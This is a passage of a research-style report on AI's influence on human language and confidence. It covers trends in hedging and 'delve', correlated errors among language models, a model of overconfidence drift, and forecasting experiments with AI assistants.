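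In *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), Anderson, Galpin and Juzek found a smaller effect in more recent recordings. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, using equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 for each podcast. To check that the talk was unscripted, they listened to a sample episode of each podcast they considered including. Of 34 words that earlier research had associated with AI, 20 occurred in the recordings. Use of these words rose by about 23% on a weighted average, compared with 3% for 87 of their synonyms.

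Fourteen of the 20 words became more common, five of them significantly, while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. "Delve" rose by 47%, but from such a low base (about three uses per million words) that chance could explain it. "Align" may have risen because people were discussing the alignment of AI systems. The researchers balanced the sample by episode rather than by word count, and Lex Fridman's long interviews grew from 21% of the material to 31%, so his guests' vocabulary could account for part of the increase.

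Anderson and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause. Many of these words were already becoming more common before 2022, so AI systems may have amplified a trend they learned from human text. To identify the cause, researchers would have to follow individual speakers for years and record how much AI-written language each encountered.

Such a change can reverse, as it did with "delve". Anderson and colleagues found that the word's rate in the abstracts of PubMed, a database of medical research, fell from about 22 per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) studied full papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. They found 0.07 uses of "delve" per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 in 2024 and 0.06 in 2026. But "underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 and then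 1.23.

People may have dropped "delve" because it had become a sign of AI-written text, but the models also changed. Yakura and colleagues report that editing by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 raised the odds of "delve" in scientific abstracts more than 300-fold, while editing by the later GPT-4o raised them only about 40-fold. Their recordings end in May 2024, too early to show whether speakers stopped using the word when writers did.

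None of these words expresses a probability, and probability words should be harder to shift. Even at its peak, "delve" appeared less than once per 10,000 words in CHI papers, while hedges appeared about 98 times. If AI tools added half a use per 10,000 words to each, "delve" would become several times as common, but hedges would increase by only half a percent. People have also heard "probably" and "might" from thousands of others since childhood, so a chatbot accounts for a much smaller share of their exposure to these words.

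### Hedges and certainty words in scientific papers

Scientists were hedging less in at least one leading journal long before they had chatbots. *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing* (Yao, Wei and Wang, 2023) found that expressions of doubt and uncertainty became significantly less common in *Science* between 1997 and 2021. According to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), Yao and colleagues counted hedges in 2,652 articles and connected the decline with an increasingly promotional style. Anyone who compared only 2021 with 2025 could mistake such a decline for an effect of ChatGPT.

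Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, guard against this by asking whether the trend itself changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They analyzed the abstracts of 638,937 preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. From the server arXiv, they took 403,247 abstracts on AI, 115,255 on statistics and 38,424 on quantitative biology, dated from January 2015 to April 2026. The other 82,011 came from medRxiv, a server for medicine, and date from June 2019 onward.

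They used an interrupted time series, which fits the monthly averages of a feature with the equation

y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I + β₃T

Here t counts the months from the start, I is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, and T counts the months since November 2022. The old trend is β₁, β₂ is any sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend. A negative β₃ can occur even while hedges are becoming more common. For example, if hedges had been rising by six per million words each year and then rose by only two, β₃ would be −4 a year.

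For this reason, Hubarava and Ineichen also extended the old trend through 2023 and 2024 and measured how far the actual level was above or below it. The table gives both results in standard deviations of the monthly averages before November 2022; "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Abstracts | Hedges: change in trend per year | Hedges: level in 2023–24 against old trend | Certainty words: change in trend per year | Certainty words: level in 2023–24 against old trend |
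|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.31 | +0.09 (n.s.) | +1.10 (n.s.) | +3.43 |
| Quantitative biology | −0.56 | −0.94 | +0.65 (n.s.) | +2.46 |
| Statistics | −0.98 | −0.89 | +0.70 | +1.50 |
| Medicine | +0.81 | +0.91 | +1.39 | +1.98 |

The trend in hedging turned downward in the three arXiv fields (AI, statistics and quantitative biology) and upward in medicine. The use of certainty words accelerated significantly only in statistics and medicine, but in 2023 and 2024 these words were more common in all four fields than the old trend predicted. In AI and quantitative biology, the increase may have come soon after ChatGPT appeared and then slowed. Medical authors now use more hedges and more certainty words than the old trends predicted, which doesn't amount to greater confidence. Hubarava and Ineichen conclude that their results don't support a universal shift toward assertiveness.

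The AI abstracts show why the difference between trend and level matters. Average hedging for 2023 and 2024 was on the old trend. If hedging had simply started to fall in November 2022 at the estimated rate, that average would have been about 1.5 standard deviations lower. Either hedging must have risen at first, or most of the decline must have come after 2024.

Measuring the changes in standard deviations may also make them look larger than they are. A monthly average over hundreds or thousands of abstracts varies little, so even a shift of three standard deviations could amount to only a few words.

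The researchers checked their choice of date by testing false dates in January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. They often found changes in the same direction at these dates, so some of the drift began before ChatGPT, but the change at November 2022 was the largest in 19 of 20 comparisons. The comparisons covered the words "across" and "moreover", dashes, word length and sentence structure, but not hedges or certainty words, so the date is less secure for those. In medicine, the period before ChatGPT also largely overlaps with the Covid-19 pandemic, when authors may have hedged in unusual ways about an unfamiliar disease.

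Abstracts differ from the full papers in how strongly they state results. Thelwall had an AI model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result, and in six of the journals the claim was weakest in the discussion section. Abstracts could therefore become bolder over time while the rest of the text stayed as cautious as before.

Kosch and colleagues avoided this problem by analyzing the full text of all 14,262 papers from CHI's 44 conferences since 1982, a total of 115.5 million words. Hedges stayed nearly constant, at 95.9 per 10,000 words in 2021–2023 and 97.8 in 2024–2026. In the years they list figures for, which go back to 1982, the rate stayed between 93 and 107. Boosters rose from 42.5 to 49.4 per 10,000 words between the same two periods, a larger shift than in any of the 37 earlier comparisons between neighboring three-year periods.

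That increase comes to seven or eight extra boosters in a paper of average length. A random paper from the later period would have a higher rate of boosters than a random paper from the earlier one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. The list of boosters includes "show" and "demonstrate", so a paper that reports more results could score higher without claiming more certainty about them.

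AI tools are only one possible cause of the change at CHI. The conference grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, which means many of the authors were new to it, and its subject matter moved toward AI. Some other changes, such as a rise in word length, began in 2021 or 2022, but the first CHI authors who could have used ChatGPT did not submit their papers until September 2023.

### Who wrote the words, and what the lists count

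Even a clear effect of AI on these papers wouldn't show that scientists had changed their own habits. Suppose AI tools edit one abstract in five and remove half of its hedges. The average then falls by 10%, just as it would if every author used one hedge fewer in ten. Belem and colleagues found that most of the models they tested strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, so it's plausible that AI editing could cause such a fall. If it does, scientists may still hedge as much as ever when they talk to a patient or a journalist.

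But readers see the same text in either case, and young researchers learn from published papers how sure to sound. AI systems also learn from these papers. Anderson and colleagues describe a possible loop in which people's language today becomes training data, then AI output, and then part of what people hear and read. A wording habit that began in AI tools could later become a human habit, and counts of words in papers would look much the same throughout.

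All of these counts rely on lists of words, which ignore context. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, tested such lists on interviews with the investor Ray Dalio and three other public figures. A list flagged 547 of Dalio's sentences as expressing high certainty, but an AI model that read whole sentences classified 135 of them as hedged and 88 as neutral. One of these sentences contained the phrase "never absolutely totally confident", which the list counted as a sign of certainty. Another contained "a certain body", where "certain" doesn't mean "sure".

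The error changed Chen's results a great deal. The word list showed Dalio sounding more certain in months when he was more negative (r = 0.85), but the AI model's classification showed a weak correlation that was not statistically significant (r = 0.21). Two widely used lists from other researchers produced the same misleading pattern. One comes from the linguist Ken Hyland, whose framework of hedges and boosters Kosch and colleagues also use.

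Chen's error rate doesn't carry over directly to scientific papers. People ramble more in interviews than in abstracts, and Chen checked the AI model against another AI model rather than against human readers. Also, if a word list misclassifies the same share of sentences every year, the direction of the trend will still be right. The trend becomes misleading if people start using the words differently, for example if they use "certain" more often to mean "particular". AI editing could cause such a change, so the lists may be least reliable in the years that matter most to this report.

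### Whether the meanings have moved

Measuring a change in meaning requires asking similar people the same question at different times, and the older collections of readings weren't designed for this. The average for "possible" is nine points higher in Duan and colleagues' list than in Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 compilation, but the two differ in their participants and rating methods, so the word's meaning may not have changed. Mosteller and Youtz's rule for "very" and for negations still roughly fits the newer list. This is weak evidence that the relations between probability words have been stable, because the newer list may include some of the same old studies.

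A slow change in meaning could be one reason the studies that Vogel and colleagues pooled often disagreed, along with differences in participants and questions. But a pooled average combines five decades into one figure, so it can't show such a change. The newest study appeared four years before ChatGPT, so the average can't show any effect of chatbots either, though it can serve as a baseline for a later survey.

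Such a survey would be cheap. If researchers asked 1,000 people about "likely" now and another 1,000 in a few years, and readings kept their standard deviation of about 11 points, the standard error of the change in the average would be

11 × √(2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.5 points

so they could detect a shift of 2 points with confidence. For "real possibility", which people read less consistently, the standard error would be about 0.8 points.

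The researchers would also need to ask about chatbots and human speakers separately, because the norm between people changes only if they interpret each other's words differently. If the certainty people inferred from each other's words fell most among the heaviest users of AI systems, inflation by AI would become a plausible explanation, although those users may have differed all along. Following the same people over time would help to separate these explanations.

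## What happens when many people consult the same advisors

When people judge something independently, some of their errors cancel. If one patient overestimates the risk of a treatment by 20 percentage points and another underestimates it by 20, their average is correct. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so a small error that everyone picks up from the same AI system can make a group's average less accurate than larger errors that its members make on their own.

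### Independent and shared errors

Suppose N people estimate a probability, each person's error has a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The variance of their average estimate is

s² (1 + (N − 1) r) / N

With s = 20 points and 1,000 people, the average has a standard deviation of 0.6 points if the errors are independent (r = 0) and 6.4 points if r = 0.1. At that correlation, adding more people hardly helps, because the standard deviation can't fall below s√r, or 6.3 points. The 1,000 people are then only as informative as about ten independent ones. A bias common to everyone, such as being 5 points too sure, stays the same size however many people one averages.

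Consulting the same AI system can create such a correlation. Suppose the 1,000 people start with independent errors and all give the AI's estimate a weight of 0.39, the average that Bailey and colleagues found for advice in general. If the AI's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of each person's error falls from 20 points to 12.8. But everyone's estimate now contains 39% of the AI's error, so the correlation between people's errors rises to 0.09. The group's average becomes less accurate, with the standard deviation of its error rising from 0.6 points to 3.9.

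Even without an AI, people's errors are rarely independent, because people read the same news and learn from the same teachers. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of a large group's average would be 8.9 points without the AI. With the AI, it would fall to 6.7 points if the AI's error were unrelated to theirs, but rise to 9.4 if the two always went in the same direction. So a shared advisor can improve even a group's average if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the group.

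A tenant who is wrong about her lease is no worse off if other tenants make the same mistake. Shared errors matter when an outcome depends on many people's judgments, as in markets, elections and forecasting panels, or when people treat agreement as evidence. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they reach the same answer independently, it has a 93% chance of being right. If all three copied it from one AI system that is right 70% of the time, the chance is still 70%. Someone who assumed the three answers were independent would be overconfident by 23 percentage points, even though the AI was perfectly calibrated and each person was only 70% sure.

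People can create this false agreement without AI. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how members of a biased group move toward the more common estimates once they see them. The group then seems to agree on a value that can be far from the truth.

### How alike different AI systems are

Consulting a second chatbot is less helpful for avoiding errors if the two chatbots tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 exam questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the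 time, compared with 13% at random.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies did. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Better AI systems may therefore make fewer errors but share more of the ones that remain. Shared errors also make models less useful for checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

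Random choice may be too low a standard, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed both collections with a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that model j handles answer option i correctly as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the option is to judge, a is how strongly the result depends on ability, and Φ converts the total into a probability. After the researchers allowed for difficulty in this way, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

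However, the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that every model shares just makes the question look hard. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models hardly seemed correlated, but the correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. The data therefore can't show whether AI systems agree because of how developers build them or because some questions mislead almost any model, though a user who gets the same wrong answer from two chatbots is misled either way.

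Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for shared errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability for each of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't) and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that an earlier study reported among people. By the formula above, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth only about 1.2 independent ones.

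The correlation of 0.77 exaggerates how similar the models' forecasts are, because every forecaster's error includes the same unpredictable outcome. If two forecasters made unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for events that happen half the time, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. To show that AI systems are unusually alike, researchers would have to compare them with people forecasting the same events.

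All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini, which is a clearer sign of shared error. A user who averaged their forecasts would still overestimate by about 11 points. Some overestimates are underconfident, however. For example, a forecast of 40% for events that happen 30% of the time is too close to 50%.

### A model of drift

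The earlier calculation of whether small shifts in confidence add up assumed that borrowed confidence fades between uses. The following model is an illustration with invented values in which people's own results correct it instead. Let b be a person's overconfidence in her unaided judgments, and let g be the gap between the confidence an AI displays and her own accuracy. If she is right 65% of the time and the AI displays 80% confidence, g is 15 points. Each week, her overconfidence moves a share p of the way toward g, and seeing how her own judgments turn out removes a share k of it:

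weekly change in b = p(g − b) − kb

Her overconfidence stops changing when the two effects balance, at

b = pg / (p + k)

With g = 15 points and p = 0.02, the result depends heavily on the rate of correction:

| Correction rate k | Overconfidence settles at | Weeks to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1.5 points | 3 |
| 0.02 | 7.5 points | 17 |
| 0.005 | 12 points | 27 |

The final level of overconfidence depends on p and k only through their ratio. A person who consults the AI half as often and sees half as many outcomes ends up just as overconfident, but takes about twice as long to get there.

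If g is negative, the same equation produces underconfidence. An expert who is right 95% of the time and works with an AI that displays 80% confidence has a g of −15 points. At a correction rate of 0.02, she ends up underconfident by 7.5 points.

One AI can therefore make some users overconfident and others underconfident. Suppose half its users are such experts and the other half are novices who are right 65% of the time. At a correction rate of 0.02, the novices would end up with 72.5% confidence and the experts with 87.5%. Average overconfidence would be zero, but the gap between the two groups' confidence would have shrunk from 30 points to 15. Other people would then find it harder to tell from someone's confidence whether to listen to her.

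People also differ in how much correction they get. If half have a k of 0.18 and the rest a k of 0.005, their average overconfidence is 6.75 points. Putting the average k into the formula would underestimate this at 2.7 points, because the people who rarely see outcomes drift much further than the average k suggests.

The model also leaves out several things that could change its results. People who learn to discount an AI would have a lower p. People who pick up confidence from AI users, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did from one another, would be exposed even if they don't use AI themselves. Many people are overconfident to begin with, so experience may not bring their overconfidence back to zero. The gap also shrinks if AI advice makes people more accurate on their own, and grows if the AI becomes more accurate and displays more confidence to match.

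Evidence about k is mixed. *As Confidence Aligns* found that immediate feedback reduced how much people's confidence moved toward an AI's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants assessed their own performance and that of a partner, either a person or an AI, over 16 sets of problems. After each set, they were told how the partner had done. They revised their view of the partner within four to six sets, but the feedback did little to correct their view of themselves. After 16 sets, people with a much weaker partner still expected to do only about as well as that partner. People may therefore learn an AI's ability long before their own.

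### What happens when beliefs spread

In Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues' *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), people became more confident after seeing one another's answers, although the group's answer had not improved. In groups of 12, 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions, such as how many murders there had been in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question. They were paid only for how close their answers were to the truth, so they had no financial reason to agree with one another.

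Seeing other answers made the students' estimates much more alike but didn't significantly reduce the error of the group's combined answer. Lorenz and colleagues treat the rise in confidence as unjustified, but it may have been partly justified. They use a theorem that relates the error of a group's average to the errors of its members:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

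If the variance of the answers falls and the error of their average stays the same, the members' average squared error must fall too. The students had become more accurate individually even though the group hadn't, so each had some reason to be surer of her own answer. But the narrower range of answers was not evidence that the group was close to the truth.

Influence from one source doesn't always harm a group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people, including this one. Groups tended to benefit from a dominant influence when the first estimates included a few wildly high ones, because it kept these from pulling the average far off. When the first estimates were more evenly spread, groups did better if everyone had an equal say. Probabilities can't exceed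 100%, so extreme guesses can't distort their average as much as they can distort an average of murder counts. A single influential AI would therefore have less of this error to prevent when people judge probabilities.

Some beliefs spread more easily because people want them to be true. In *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, Oprea and Yuksel (2021) gave people an intelligence test and asked them how likely it was that they had scored in the top half. After 45 seconds, each participant could see the changing estimate of a partner who had scored in the same half. People raised their estimates when the partner was more optimistic but didn't lower them when the partner was more pessimistic. Overconfidence grew, especially among those in the bottom half. Estimates didn't drift this way when people couldn't see a partner's estimate, or when the groups were random and unrelated to intelligence.

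If people respond to an AI's confidence in the same lopsided way, the errors of novices and experts in the drift model would no longer cancel out. Suppose p is 0.02 for upward shifts and 0.005 for downward ones. Novices would still end up overconfident by 7.5 points, but experts would be underconfident by only 3, so the population would be overconfident by 2.25 points on average. But Cheng and colleagues' modest partners did lower people's self-rankings, so the asymmetry may not apply everywhere.

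Halfway through the task, Oprea and Yuksel gave both partners a test result that they knew was 75% reliable. People then gave good and bad news equal weight, and average beliefs moved back close to those of people who had never seen a partner's estimate. The researchers think people weigh good and bad news unequally when they don't know how accurate someone else's belief is, because they can then trust the belief they like. Publishing how often an AI is right would make that harder to do with an AI's advice.

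### Loops between people and AI

People's errors can also return to them through an AI. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had 50 people judge whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these answers chose it 65% of the time. The program exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent, which made "more sad" a useful guess. It didn't exaggerate the bias when the researchers trained it on accurate answers with the same slight bias.

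Another 50 people then judged new sets, seeing the biased program's answer to each set only after giving their own, so they couldn't copy it. Their share of "more sad" answers still rose from 50% before they saw any of the program's answers to 61% in the last block of the experiment. There was no such rise when the same procedure used answers from other people instead.

In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. A program that overestimated the percentage by 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points within 30 trials. In a longer follow-up, people's bias averaged 5 points and grew by about a point with each block. A program that was always right reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two programs influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more, so they would have had little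 reason to correct for the biased one.

These results come closer than most to showing a drift that builds up with use, and they show that the drift can also be for the better. But each experiment was short, and the results concern bias in what people see rather than overconfidence. An AI could make someone's estimates systematically too high without making her any surer of them.

Recent economic theory describes longer loops. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who repeatedly update a belief by listening to their acquaintances and to an AI:

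new belief = (1 − β) × weighted average of acquaintances' beliefs + β × AI's output

new AI output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of everyone's beliefs

Here β is how much a person relies on the AI, and a lower ρ means the AI's output follows people's current beliefs more quickly. Everyone eventually holds the same belief, and the question is how far that belief is from the average of the information people started with.

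An AI that updates too quickly takes in beliefs it has just helped to form, which gives even more influence to opinions that people already repeat too often within a large group. Developers then can't choose training weights that reliably improve the final belief unless they know the social network in detail. Such weights do exist if the AI updates slowly enough. Separate AIs for different topics or communities do better than a single global one, because an error in one doesn't spread to the others. The model behind these results describes what people believe but not how sure they are, so overconfidence can enter only as an error in the belief itself.

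*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how good AI advice can erode shared knowledge. A person who studies her own problem also adds a little to what everyone knows, as when a programmer posts a solution online. If an AI solves the problem for her, she has less reason to make the effort. In the model, general knowledge can eventually vanish when the AI is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, even though each person chooses sensibly. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this collapse less likely.

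In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel (2026) distinguishes what this model proves from popular summaries of it and argues that a collapse isn't inevitable. Kallel describes the evidence as partial and cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. That decline concerns effort and doesn't show that programmers have become overconfident. Reduced effort and overconfidence could still reinforce each other. If people stop working on problems themselves and publishing the results, they have fewer outcomes to learn from, which would lower k in the drift model.

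### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Forecasting is a good way to study these effects because researchers can compare every judgment with what happened. In late 2023, for Schoenegger, Park and colleagues' *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the number of commercial flights on a particular day and the dollar-ruble exchange rate. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots. One used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to forecast carefully. Another used the same model, told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. The comparison group got an older, weaker chatbot that didn't make forecasts.

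The overconfident assistant was a poor forecaster. When the researchers asked it the six questions directly, its answers were all too high, by between 13% and 471%. People who used it nevertheless made more accurate forecasts than the comparison group. The errors below are in units of the comparison group's spread of errors on each question, so lower is better:

| Chatbot | Individual error, all questions | Individual error, without Bitcoin question | Error of group's median, all questions | Error of group's median, without Bitcoin question |
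|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Careful | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

A question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network distorted the overall results. Many participants gave numbers far too low, possibly because they confused computing power with Bitcoin's price, and the overconfident assistant's high forecasts happened to help. Without that question, both assistants still made individuals more accurate, but the overconfident one nearly doubled the error of the group's median forecast. This is what we would expect if it prevented many wild guesses but pulled everyone's forecasts too high. The researchers decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, so this result needs to be replicated. They conclude that the trial does not clearly show how AI affects a group's accuracy.

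The trial also provides little evidence about how much AI reduces the diversity of forecasts. On all six questions, the sizes of people's errors varied less among those using either assistant than in the comparison group. This is consistent with a loss of diversity, but errors can become more alike in size even if some forecasts are too high and others too low.

The gains from the overconfident assistant are evidence against the idea that overconfident advice generally makes people's judgments worse. They don't show that its users were well calibrated, because participants gave single numbers and never said how sure they were. Someone might have made a better forecast and become far too certain of it. The researchers could have tested this by asking for a range that participants were 90% sure contained the answer, then counting how often it did. The comparison group also had a chatbot, so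 the trial doesn't show how people would have done without AI.

### The records of AI forecasters

How useful AI is to forecasters also depends on its own record. In Spiro's comparison, the Metaculus community was much more accurate than any of the three models. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better), expected calibration error and how much each model overestimated the chance of an event:

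| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Average overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.079 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.149 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.115 | 11.8 |
| Metaculus community | 0.084 | – | – |

GPT-4o's forecasts were 11.8 points too high on average, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Lowering them all by that amount would improve its Brier score by the square of the error, or 0.014, to 0.169. Most of its disadvantage came from being worse at predicting which events would happen.

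These scores are a poor guide to what AI forecasters can do now. The models are several generations old, and Spiro told them to reply with only a number, using just the question and its background description. Some of the events also happened before the models' training ended, so the models may have known a few of the answers. Spiro notes that AI forecasters improved steadily in Metaculus tournaments in 2024 and 2025 but remained behind the best human forecasters. As AI forecasts become better than people's, following them will improve individual judgments more often, but the risk that one system's mistake reaches everyone will remain.

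Spiro also tested whether AI errors had spread to the Metaculus community. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared, he compared the community's forecasts from before November 2022 with those from February 2023 or later. The forecasts had moved toward the three models' later forecasts, but they had also moved toward the truth. Once he allowed for that, a gap of 10 points between the models and the community predicted a shift of only 0.2 points toward the models, which chance could explain.

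This is weak evidence that nothing spread. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The later forecasts could have been made as early as two months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters would have relied on it. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so they may be less inclined than most people to defer to AI.

People and AI may also share errors because the AI learned them from people. Before ChatGPT, the community overestimated the likelihood of events in much the same subjects as the models did (r = 0.87). In technology, both were too high by 25 points. But this comparison covers only five subjects, and the resemblance disappeared among 60 later questions, though that may be due to chance. If AI systems do repeat people's mistakes, consulting one would often confirm an error instead of exposing it.

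### How a shared advisor could improve judgment

A shared advisor is also easier to correct than millions of separate people. If a developer finds that events an AI rates as 70% likely happen only 68% of the time, one change can correct its estimates for every user. With 10,000 outcomes, the developer could measure this bias to within about half a point, although many users never report how the advice turned out.

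An AI could also teach forecasting habits by example. It could start with how often similar events happen, adjust for what is different this time, give a percentage, and later report whether the event occurred. The careful assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' trial followed roughly the first three steps, and its users made better forecasts. Nobody tested whether they forecast better afterward without it. Glickman and Sharot's accurate program improved people's own estimates, which suggests people can learn from a good advisor, not just copy it.

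Even a perfectly calibrated AI can make less accurate users overconfident, so it would need to do more than display its own confidence. If it also recorded a user's unaided forecasts and told her how often they came true, it would increase k in the drift model. Raising k from 0.02 to 0.18 would cut her eventual overconfidence from 7.5 points to 1.5 without making the AI understate its confidence. She would have to make a forecast before seeing the AI's, which many users might find tedious.

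### Where feedback is fast and where it isn't

Such a record helps only if outcomes arrive, and fields differ greatly in how soon they do:

| Field | When people usually learn the outcome | What makes learning harder |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, delivery times and sports results | Hours or days | Little, if people keep track |
| Programming | Minutes, for faults that tests catch | Security flaws can stay hidden for years |
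| Short-term trading | Days | Luck can look like skill |
| Medical diagnosis | Days to years | Many patients recover even after a wrong diagnosis |
| Legal advice | Months or years | Many disputes never reach a court |
| Long-range political and economic forecasts | Years | Few events are similar enough to compare |
| Careers and raising children | Years, if ever | Nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out |

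Feedback also varies within a field. An emergency doctor learns quickly whether a patient's heart has stopped, but may never hear whether someone she sent home had the illness she suspected. Hospitals could correct her more often by telling her what happened to patients after they left.

Drift should be weakest in fields like weather forecasting and strongest in fields like career advice. Chatbots may reduce this difference because people ask the same one all kinds of questions. Someone who has watched an assistant get the weather and her code right for months has good reason to trust it on those subjects. She may then trust it just as much on her child's schooling, where she has never been able to check its advice.
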